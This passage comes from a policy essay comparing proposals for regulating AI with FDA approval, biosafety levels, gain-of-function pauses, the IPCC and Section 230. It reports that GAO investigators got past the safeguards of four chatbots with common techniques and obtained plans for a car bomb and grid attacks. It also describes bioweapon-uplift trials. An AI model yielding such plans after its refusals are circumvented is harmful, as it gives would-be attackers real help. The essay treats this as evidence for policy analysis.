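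Some harms don't show up in individuals. If every bank used the same model to judge loans, one mistake could shut the same people out of credit everywhere, even if each bank's own trial had gone well. Researchers would have to compare whole markets or towns to detect this, and by then the product would already be in wide use.

### What Europe borrowed

The European Union's AI Act follows a different tradition, in which the maker of a product checks it against legal requirements and then declares that it conforms. Toys and lifts carry the CE mark on this basis. The act applies the method to high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers must manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight before they put a system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the act lists, providers assess the system themselves.

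Carpenter and Ezell distinguish this from FDA-style approval because no public agency examines the evidence and decides whether to allow the product. European medical device law is only a little closer to the American system. Governments designate private organisations, called "notified bodies", to certify the riskier devices.

The AI Act shares several features with the EU's 2017 medical device regulation. It defines "intended purpose" in similar words, as the use a system's provider describes in instructions and sales material. Both laws require quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, and lets the manufacturer combine the paperwork. Much of this is standard in EU product law, so not all of it came from medicine.

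The legislators also let a provider describe planned updates to a high-risk system in the original assessment and make them later without a new assessment, much as a manufacturer can under an FDA change control plan.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because the law was built around a product's intended purpose, and these models have no definite one. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no specific rules for them, and legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules require documentation from most providers and more from the makers of the most powerful models, but they do not require a conformity assessment before release.

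*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an earlier Ada Lovelace Institute criticism that the act concentrates its duties at the moment a product enters the market and neglects what happens afterwards. Checks at that moment can also fail. Under medical device law, a private certifier, known as a notified body, had certified the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal broke in 2010 and helped to bring about the stricter regulation of 2017. If an outside certifier can miss such a fraud, a company's assessment of its own hiring software deserves some suspicion.

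### The drug lag

The opposing argument starts with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more safety data. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective. This was an odd remedy, because the existing safety review had worked and the problem with thalidomide was its safety, not its effectiveness.

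The number of new drugs fell sharply. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the amendments had cut it by more than half, and that the lost drugs were not mainly useless ones. Others found that some medicines reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, and called the delay a "drug lag". Families of people killed by a bad drug can testify before Congress, but the victims of a delay are hard to identify, because someone who dies while a good drug is under review seldom knows that it exists.

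Part of the decline probably had other causes, since new drugs were becoming scarcer in Britain too. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe gradually moved away from the looser system and adopted stricter standards like the American ones, and that many observers now consider European drug regulation the tougher of the two.

In June 2026 the economist Tomas Philipson said that most of the decade a drug spends in development goes on trials of effectiveness, not safety, as Macias (2026) reported in *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*. AI Now wants AI regulators to examine effectiveness as well as safety, arguing that they can't decide whether a system's risks are worth taking without evidence of its benefits. Philipson's point suggests that gathering this evidence would be the slow part of approval. A regulator could avoid much of the delay by testing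 only for danger and letting customers decide whether a chatbot is useful, but it then couldn't weigh a moderate risk against a large benefit.

Brian Miller, a hospital physician who had worked at the FDA and three other federal agencies, made a related argument to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024. According to Gabby Miller's transcript (2024), *Joint Hearing on “Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth”*, he warned that going too far with regulation now would be "like putting airbags in cars in 1920". He most feared that hospitals would not use AI, because he thought care that relies entirely on people is often unsafe already. He gave telehealth as an example of harmful delay, saying it had been possible for about 20 years but became standard only after a pandemic in which a million Americans died.

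His point about existing care is strong, since a regulator should compare a medical AI tool with a tired doctor, not a perfect one. The airbag comparison is weaker. Airbags would have been premature in 1920, but cars killed about 12,000 Americans that year, and better brakes and driving tests were already possible.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Brian J. Miller*, Miller (2024) recommends "both streamlining and strengthening FDA oversight" rather than abolishing the agency's role. He treats the FDA as the regulator of medical AI, not as a template for regulating everything else. He proposes adding voluntary routes to approval for medical software. These would accept evidence from accredited laboratories or simulations as well as from trials. He also asks the agency to say which kinds of AI need little or no oversight.

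Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a similar argument at that hearing. He accepted existing licences for AI in medicine, drones and driverless cars, but not a new one for all AI. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, passed on a warning from Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Evidence from the drug industry partly supports this warning. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which small companies often can't afford, and suggested lighter rules for developers with few users.

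### Monitoring after sale

The phrase "FDA for AI" draws attention to approval, although much of the agency's work, including collecting reports of harm, comes after it. For a general-purpose product, these reports have an advantage over trials because nobody has to decide beforehand which outcomes to measure, so a parent or a doctor can report something that no tester had thought of. Carpenter and Ezell note that the federal government's AI advisory committee called for a reporting system for AI incidents, with the FDA's as a reference point.

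In some ways monitoring should be easier for AI than for drugs. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers has records of the conversations and can withdraw a faulty version from everyone at once, whereas a drug company can't see what happens after a patient swallows a pill. Neither advantage applies to a model that people have downloaded, and users may reasonably object to a government agency searching their conversations.

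However, AI Now found that the FDA is much weaker after approval than before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A company already selling its product has less reason to hurry. Doctors and insurers provide a second check by refusing to prescribe or pay for a doubtful drug, but nobody provides such a check when a person uses a chatbot at home.

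Drug companies still try to stay on good terms with the agency because they will need its approval for their next product. Monitoring therefore works partly because the agency also controls approval. An AI regulator that could only collect reports and impose fines would lack this leverage over developers, and AI Now observes that large technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense.

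The FDA's history shows the limits of acting only after a drug is on sale. Under the 1906 law, the federal government could remove mislabelled or adulterated drugs but could not demand proof that drugs were safe before they were sold. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibiotic in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year, Congress required a safety review before new drugs could be sold.

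That first review was less strict than today's. A company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. A similar rule might suit AI better than full approval, provided officials knew what to test for. It would give them time to test for a few serious dangers, but they couldn't delay a model just by failing to decide.

### Safety cases

Supporters of review before release also answer the problem of endpoints by asking for a safety case. The developer makes a specific claim, for example that a model would not give a beginner useful help with making a pathogen, and presents evidence for it. Showing that the model lacks the knowledge may be enough for a weak model, but for a stronger one the developer would have to show that the safeguards hold up against determined attackers. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument, and after updating the model, the developer revises the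 parts that no longer hold.

A safety case is more flexible than a clinical trial, because developers can use different evidence for different models. Other industries already use safety cases. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

But the reviewers still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and each claim needs its own test. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that the method assumes someone can specify a system's risks in advance, which is doubtful for AI that adapts and interacts with other systems. The argument can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe.

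A safety case also need not show that the product has benefits, which is half of what the FDA examines. Reviews would be faster, but regulators would lack the evidence of benefits that AI Now wants them to weigh against the risks. Marcus asked for both a safety case and evidence of benefits in 2023, so his plan would still need to address the endpoint problem.

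## Pandemics, biosafety levels and preparedness

When lawmakers talk about AI and disease, they usually either compare AI to a pandemic, because it spreads, grows quickly and crosses borders, or warn that someone could use AI to start one. People can argue about how well the analogy fits, but the warning is a forecast about misuse and would be just as serious if AI were nothing like a virus.

Speakers often conflate the danger of AI that copies itself with the danger of AI that helps someone make a pathogen. When Blumenthal opened the hearing of 25 July 2023, he described the public's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" and, in the same sentence, of "pandemic-grade viruses" that it might create, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bengio likewise mentioned computer and biological viruses together when he argued for international rules. The two dangers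 need different precautions. A government would want a way to shut down every copy of a model that copies itself. It would want filters on chatbot answers and checks on who buys synthetic DNA if the danger were a person asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen.

### A danger ranked with pandemics

The best-known pairing of AI with pandemics came eight weeks before that hearing. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. In *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, Zahn (2023) put the total at about 350.

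The sentence ranks AI with other dangers but doesn't claim that they work in similar ways, and it proposes no policy. Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, told a Senate forum that a widely covered statement, apparently this one, had drawn a "highly questionable analogy between AI and nuclear weapons" without credible reasons. The statement is strictly a ranking rather than an analogy, but a ranking also needs evidence, which a single sentence has no room for.

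Legislators seem to have borrowed the statement's idea more than its wording. Blumenthal told the July witnesses that many other experts had also spoken of an existential threat, but he didn't quote the statement. That December, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a forum on long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). In its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), ITIF, a technology think tank, listed help with designing pathogens among the fears about "God-like AI" and said the charge that developers were playing God was misleading.

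At a panel with two Chinese scholars, Bernie Sanders also said the world had come together to prevent nuclear war and to address pandemics, then asked whether it had done so for AI, according to a transcript from Pekingnology. Pandemics are a doubtful example of cooperation. Rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. When they adopted it in May 2025, they left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to later talks.

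### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, separates AI's risks more carefully than the senators did, sorting them by when they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present, large-scale misuse might be two to three years away, and the loss of control over AI would come later. He had signed the extinction statement, but he thought such distant risks were hard to make policy for and might be best approached through nearer ones that "serve as practice".

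Among the nearer risks, Amodei worried most about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps for making a biological weapon that aren't available on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

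Amodei based this on three trends: the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or roughly 30-fold in two years at the slowest rates and 8,000-fold in three years at the fastest. That range is very wide, and the step from computing power to laboratory skill was a judgement. Senators also couldn't check the underlying study, because he described it only in outline and offered private briefings on the rest.

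None of his recommendations came from public health. He wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted the mandatory safety tests he proposed to cover national security risks first, and conceded that the tests might slow AI development substantially. He also wanted more money for the science of testing, preferably through the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

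Two months later, Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation, made a stronger claim to a subcommittee chaired by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. He testified that existing AI could assist "biological attacks that would cause pandemics", according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Another witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the American bioweapons programme in the Second World War had needed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s, he said, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps with a handful of scientists, but still failed. If the cult failed because it lacked expertise, an AI system that supplied it would be dangerous.

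### What later tests found

Researchers can test part of the forecast by comparing how well one group does with the internet alone and another does with the internet and a model. In January 2024 Alstott's own organisation published such a test, in which teams planned biological attacks. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with and without AI. OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students that month and found at most a mild improvement. These results make the assistance sound less alarming, but they don't strictly contradict Alstott, because a model can assist someone without being much better than a search engine.

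The results changed as models improved. In April 2025 researchers tested OpenAI's o3 on difficult questions about virology laboratory work. It got about 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. In May 2025, 22 months after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic found in a small trial that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on plans for acquiring a bioweapon, against 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it added them.

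Having a plan does not mean a person can carry out the laboratory work, though. In the summer of 2025 another group of researchers had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, which is no meaningful difference. Later models might help more, and skilled users might benefit more than novices. On the published evidence, Amodei was broadly right about the knowledge models would have by 2025, but it is much less clear that they enabled untrained people to carry out an attack.

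### Levels borrowed from the laboratory

The clearest borrowing from biosafety came from a company, Anthropic. Its new policy took effect on 19 September 2023, the day of Hassan's hearing, and was built on "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Anthropic (2023) committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the precautions for the next level. The table compares the two scales, using standard examples for the laboratories.

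| Level | Typical organism | Laboratory precautions | AI model, as of 2023 | Anthropic's precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic hygiene on an open bench | A chess program | None |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, cabinets for work that makes splashes or sprays | Claude 2 | Basic security, misuse filters, tests for signs of level 3 |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Controlled airflow, sealed rooms | One that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of autonomy | Protection against theft by criminals, attack tests by experts before release |
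| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The analogy works well in one respect. A laboratory has to control what people do with an organism and also prevent it from escaping. Anthropic likewise separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, since someone might steal the model.

The biosafety analogy works less well for deciding which level applies. A laboratory usually knows which organism it will receive, because doctors and scientists have already studied it, but a developer learns what a model can do only by building and testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels described systems nobody had built, whereas the top biosafety level covers pathogens that exist. Its answer was to test for warning signs during training and to define each new level before reaching it.

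Biologists also have to handle organisms they don't understand. When a new coronavirus appeared in early 2020, laboratories that grew it generally used level 3 precautions while they learned more. Anthropic did much the same in 2025, when it applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Assuming danger until tests show otherwise may be more useful to AI developers than the numbered scale.

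The levels also differ in who enforces them. Federal health agencies publish the biosafety guidance, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own compliance, and could rewrite the levels. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause whether or not competitors did. California's SB 53 now gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, but it doesn't prescribe levels.

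Bengio also suggested to the senators that universities set up ethics boards for AI research, as they have for biology and medicine, because a rich bad actor could turn academic code into something dangerous. Such a board can stop a project before it starts, whereas a company's own safety levels apply only to that company.

### The gain-of-function pause

People who want to pause AI development can point to a biological precedent. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and some scientists had used it to make bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. In 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House halted new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The government lifted the pause in December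 2017, after the health department adopted a process for reviewing proposals.

The 2014 pause shows that a government can halt promising research before a disaster and restart it later under new rules. But the pause worked mainly by withholding government money. Leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so to pause their work Congress would have to prohibit it, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. Blumenthal told the July 2023 witnesses that he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared AI to a gold rush.

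It is also harder to define which research needs review in AI than in biology. Officials could single out three kinds of virus and ask whether an experiment was likely to make them more dangerous. A similar test for AI would cover every frontier training run, because developers train larger models expecting them to be more capable. Even in biology, the review process did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

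### Reporting and early warning

The senators took the idea of incident reporting from rules for medicines and transport, although it resembles disease surveillance. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal cited those rules, particularly the Federal Aviation Administration's collection of accident reports. He observed that an AI company had no duty to tell anyone when it had an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" moment. All three witnesses supported such a duty. Amodei said Anthropic was already trying out a way to warn other companies about biological risks.

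Reporting duties have gone further in law than the other ideas. California, New York and the European Union have adopted them for some AI developers, but Congress had not passed a general requirement by early December 2026.

Proposals closer to public health have done less well. In July 2023 Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills that would have required the health department to assess whether AI could help create pathogens and to plan a response. Neither became law. The Biden administration did require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Trump ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025. The case for screening depends on the forecast rather than on any likeness between AI and a disease.

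Disease surveillance relies on cases that a clinician can recognise, which an early-warning system for AI would lack. In 1981 doctors in Los Angeles reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young men. AIDS was still unknown, but the doctors could see that something was wrong. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about growing viruses in order to cause harm may look exactly like a student. Some AI incidents are easier to spot, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which had a victim who could report it, but dangerous advice may leave no visible trace until someone uses it.

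Companies can search for suspicious patterns in conversations on their own systems, but not in conversations with copies of a model that other people run. Public health officials, by contrast, can often trace an outbreak even when nobody knows where it began.

### Whether biology crowded out other dangers

Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) presented biology as the main subject of the July hearing, but senators spent much of their time on elections, privacy, musicians' pay, chip factories in Taiwan and the low wages of Kenyan workers who had screened material for ChatGPT. The coverage was narrower than the hearing, and some later proposals were narrow too, including the Romney group's 2024 licensing framework. A focus on weapons leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination in hiring.

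Amodei replied that regulators have to start with something they can test. He told the senators that tests for one danger would provide "a scaffolding" for tests of many others. The record partly supports him, since researchers could run controlled trials on bioweapons planning but not on human extinction. Working on a concrete threat also allowed researchers to find that a fear was exaggerated, as they did in the early trials.

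By late 2026 Congress was examining AI risks well beyond biology. On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026) lists witnesses from two organisations that test AI models. On 18 November Hassan, who will chair the full committee from January 2027, announced that one of her first hearings would be on AI risks. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes her as saying, "We need to act now."

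Hassan was responding to a report she had requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a car bomb, and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid with a drone or firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO thought that assembling it would otherwise have taken weeks or months. According to Mascaro, some details were wrong, such as the position of roads. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by lying about what it was for.

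The tests raise doubts about Amodei's argument about scaffolding. All four systems at first refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. Three years of work on biological misuse had evidently not produced safeguards that reliably stopped the systems from helping with a car bomb. The safeguards against biological misuse may be stronger, but GAO didn't test them.

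## Climate change and international scientific panels

Trials of whether AI helps people carry out biological attacks have given mixed results. A legislator who wants an overall assessment of such studies can ask a witness, but the witness may know only some of them and may have a stake in the answer. Climate negotiators can consult the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Senator Coons recommended the IPCC as a model in May 2023.

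AI also affects the climate directly, because data centres use a lot of electricity. That is a question about power supply, and its importance doesn't depend on the idea of copying the IPCC.

### How the climate panel works

The IPCC's members are governments, 195 of them according to a factsheet from the IPCC (2024). The panel does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess what others have published, in a process that the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out:

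1. Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected officers choose among them.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it. The authors must consider every comment, and the panel later publishes the comments and replies.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft, along with a short summary for policymakers.
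5. Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report as a whole.

The authors also attach standard terms to their findings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

Line-by-line approval gives the summary its authority, because a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss it. The authors attend the session to make sure any change is consistent with the full report, according to a second IPCC factsheet (2024). But governments can still keep a true statement out. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes a session at which Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear in the summary.

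The IPCC makes no policy recommendations and can't enforce anything. It is also slow, publishing a major assessment every five to seven years. The current cycle began in July 2023, and by October 2026 governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish its three main reports. Some countries want all three in time for a UN review of climate progress in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, under which the last report would come out between September 2028 and July 2029.

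The October meeting also failed to settle the budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 in early December but put off the timetable until March. In January 2026 President Trump had ordered the United States to leave the panel. Proposals for an IPCC for AI are therefore modeled on a panel that is struggling to do its work.

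### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

The idea spread quickly in the autumn of 2023. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a forum in Washington that such a body would "feed accurate information to policymakers". He and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, then argued for one in an article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Eight days later, they and five others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023).

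Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also wanted a body like the IPCC. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he thought the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. That comparison is about how much is at stake, so it would support a treaty or a ban as readily as a panel.

A panel would place fewer demands on AI companies than a licence would, so executives have an obvious reason to like the idea. Amodei, at least, was not offering it as a substitute for binding rules, since he had asked senators for mandatory safety tests three months earlier.

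In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel of the free-market think tank called Schmidt's idea a "historic mistake" and pointed to widespread criticism of the IPCC's reports. If Broughel's worry is that one official account of the science could crowd out others, it applies more strongly to AI than to climate science, because AI researchers disagree about much more.

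### Two panels

Governments at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them. Like IPCC reports, it recommends no specific policies.

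The United Nations created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

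| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | More than 100 experts | 40 experts with three-year terms |
| Governments' role | Set the scope and approve the summary | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members and discuss the report |
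| Frequency | Every five to seven years | Roughly yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
| Main result in 2026 | A budget for 2027 | Second edition, 3 February | Preliminary report, 1 July |

Both AI bodies kept the IPCC's method of assessing existing research and its rule against prescribing policy, but dropped government approval of the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the support of advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, but leaves its experts "full discretion" over the content. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments.

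This made the AI reports much faster to produce. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published less than four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It also meant that no government had committed itself to the findings. The United States supported the first safety report but declined to back the second, and it opposed the UN panel from the start. Saudi Arabia has often tried to weaken the IPCC's summaries, but it has to argue its case to the other governments and then approve the result.

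The two reports overlap heavily. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) relies on the safety report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. A legislator who finds the same conclusion in both reports shouldn't count it as two independent opinions.

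The UN panel's scope is wider in most respects, covering jobs, languages, children's rights and the environment as well as safety. But it excludes military uses, which is a large gap given how often members of Congress discuss AI as a contest with China.

### Summits

Climate policy also provides a model for yearly conferences. Countries that joined the UN climate treaty of 1992 have met almost every year since 1995, and the IPCC's assessments inform their negotiations. The AI summits are similar, with a rotating host, government ministers and a closing declaration, but they are not held under a treaty.

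| Summit | Main results |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on AI risks by 28 countries and the EU, and the commission for the safety report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies, and an agreement to link national AI safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
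| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, which the United States did endorse |

Without a treaty, each AI summit host can choose a new subject. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The host of a climate summit can change the emphasis too, but countries still have to report their emissions and submit new targets.

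The promises 16 companies made in Seoul were the most specific result. Each company said it would publish a plan defining what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Most published something, and California's SB 53 later made such plans compulsory for large developers. The promise to stop has been less durable. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the 16, gave up its unconditional commitment to pause.

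The UN panel describes the summits and other venues for discussing AI as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests a permanent platform at the United Nations. The panel is a UN body and so has an interest in this suggestion, but its description is accurate. The closest equivalent to a climate conference is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, although governments currently have no AI treaty to negotiate over. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its report there (United Nations, 2026).

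### What the panels can measure

Climate scientists study quantities that anyone with the right instruments can check. An observatory in Hawaii has measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1958 and publishes the results. Oil companies kept some of their climate research private, but they couldn't stop anyone else from measuring the atmosphere.

The underlying physics is also stable. A standard approximation for the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps is

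ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where C is the concentration now, C₀ is the concentration at the start, and ΔF is in watts per square metre. Doubling the concentration adds about 3.7 watts. In 1979 a group of American scientists estimated that a doubling would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4°C. A government that read a ten-year-old assessment would have missed some detail, but not much of the basic picture.

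AI has no such stable relationship, because training methods keep improving. The UN panel's report shows how fast test scores can rise. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

An IPCC cycle would be too slow for AI. The current one started when GPT-4 was the leading model, and its main reports are still at least a year away. Even the AI panels have trouble keeping up. The text of the first safety report was finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication.

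The International AI Safety Report now includes shorter updates between editions. One on recent gains in capability came out in October 2025, before the second edition. The UN panel also plans briefs on urgent topics, possibly including child safety and the environment. Such updates keep the findings fairly current, but they can't provide evidence that nobody outside the companies has.

According to the UN panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Those firms largely design their own safety tests. Government experts mostly see only the results that developers choose to share, and the panel can't demand more. It cites documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe the limits that leading developers set for themselves. The IPCC can also use industry reports, but it can compare them with a large independent literature.

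The panel describes what is missing by using other analogies, the independent assessments of medicines and aircraft. This is sensible, and it shows that a scientific panel is not really an alternative to regulation, because somebody has to require the tests before a panel can assess the results. Climate policy worked this way too. The 1992 treaty obliged governments to report their emissions, and the IPCC writes the technical guidelines for counting them.

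The IPCC's work on methods gets little attention in proposals for an IPCC for AI, but it may be the part most worth copying. The UN's AI panel notes that AI companies have no common standard for analysing how people use their products while protecting privacy. If the panel wrote one, or a standard form for reporting incidents, legislatures could put it into law, and later reports would have better data.

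On some questions, the evidence is still too thin for any panel to settle. One study cited by the UN panel found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. On biological weapons, the panel concludes that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. That conclusion is consistent with the mixed results of the trials, but it would be little help to a senator deciding whether to require a licence.

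### From a report to a law

Agreement on the science did not by itself reduce emissions. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and the world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did then. Emissions might have been even higher without the panel, and its reports helped bring about the climate agreements of 1992, 1997 and 2015. But governments that accepted the findings still disagreed about who should pay.

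IPCC reports have had the most effect where a national institution turned them into advice. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The British government then asked its Committee on Climate Change, which has a legal duty to advise on emissions targets, how the country should respond. The committee recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019.

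California has come closest to this with AI. The expert report behind SB 53 drew on the first International AI Safety Report, including its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The safety report had some influence on the law, although it was only one of the experts' sources.

So far, the UN panel has drawn on material from Congress more clearly than Congress has drawn on the panel's work. The panel's references include the GUARD Act (a 2025 Senate bill on chatbots and children) and a mother's testimony to a Senate subcommittee about the harm chatbots can do. Senator Hassan promised hearings in response to the Government Accountability Office's chatbot tests. Congress can direct that office to investigate a particular question, and the office can test the models itself instead of waiting for a published study.

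## Social media and liability for harm

Many senators say that Congress shielded online platforms from lawsuits in 1996, left them largely alone while they grew, and then could not undo the harm. Both the GUARD Act and the mother's testimony that the UN panel cited came from a debate about how to avoid repeating that mistake with AI. The senators' account has led to some proposals that would let injured people sue AI companies and others that would keep children away from the riskiest chatbots.

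### The shield of 1996

Congress wrote Section 230 to override a 1995 court decision. A New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a libel that an anonymous user had posted, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive posts and so behaved like a publisher. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Section 230 barred courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, so services could take down harmful posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

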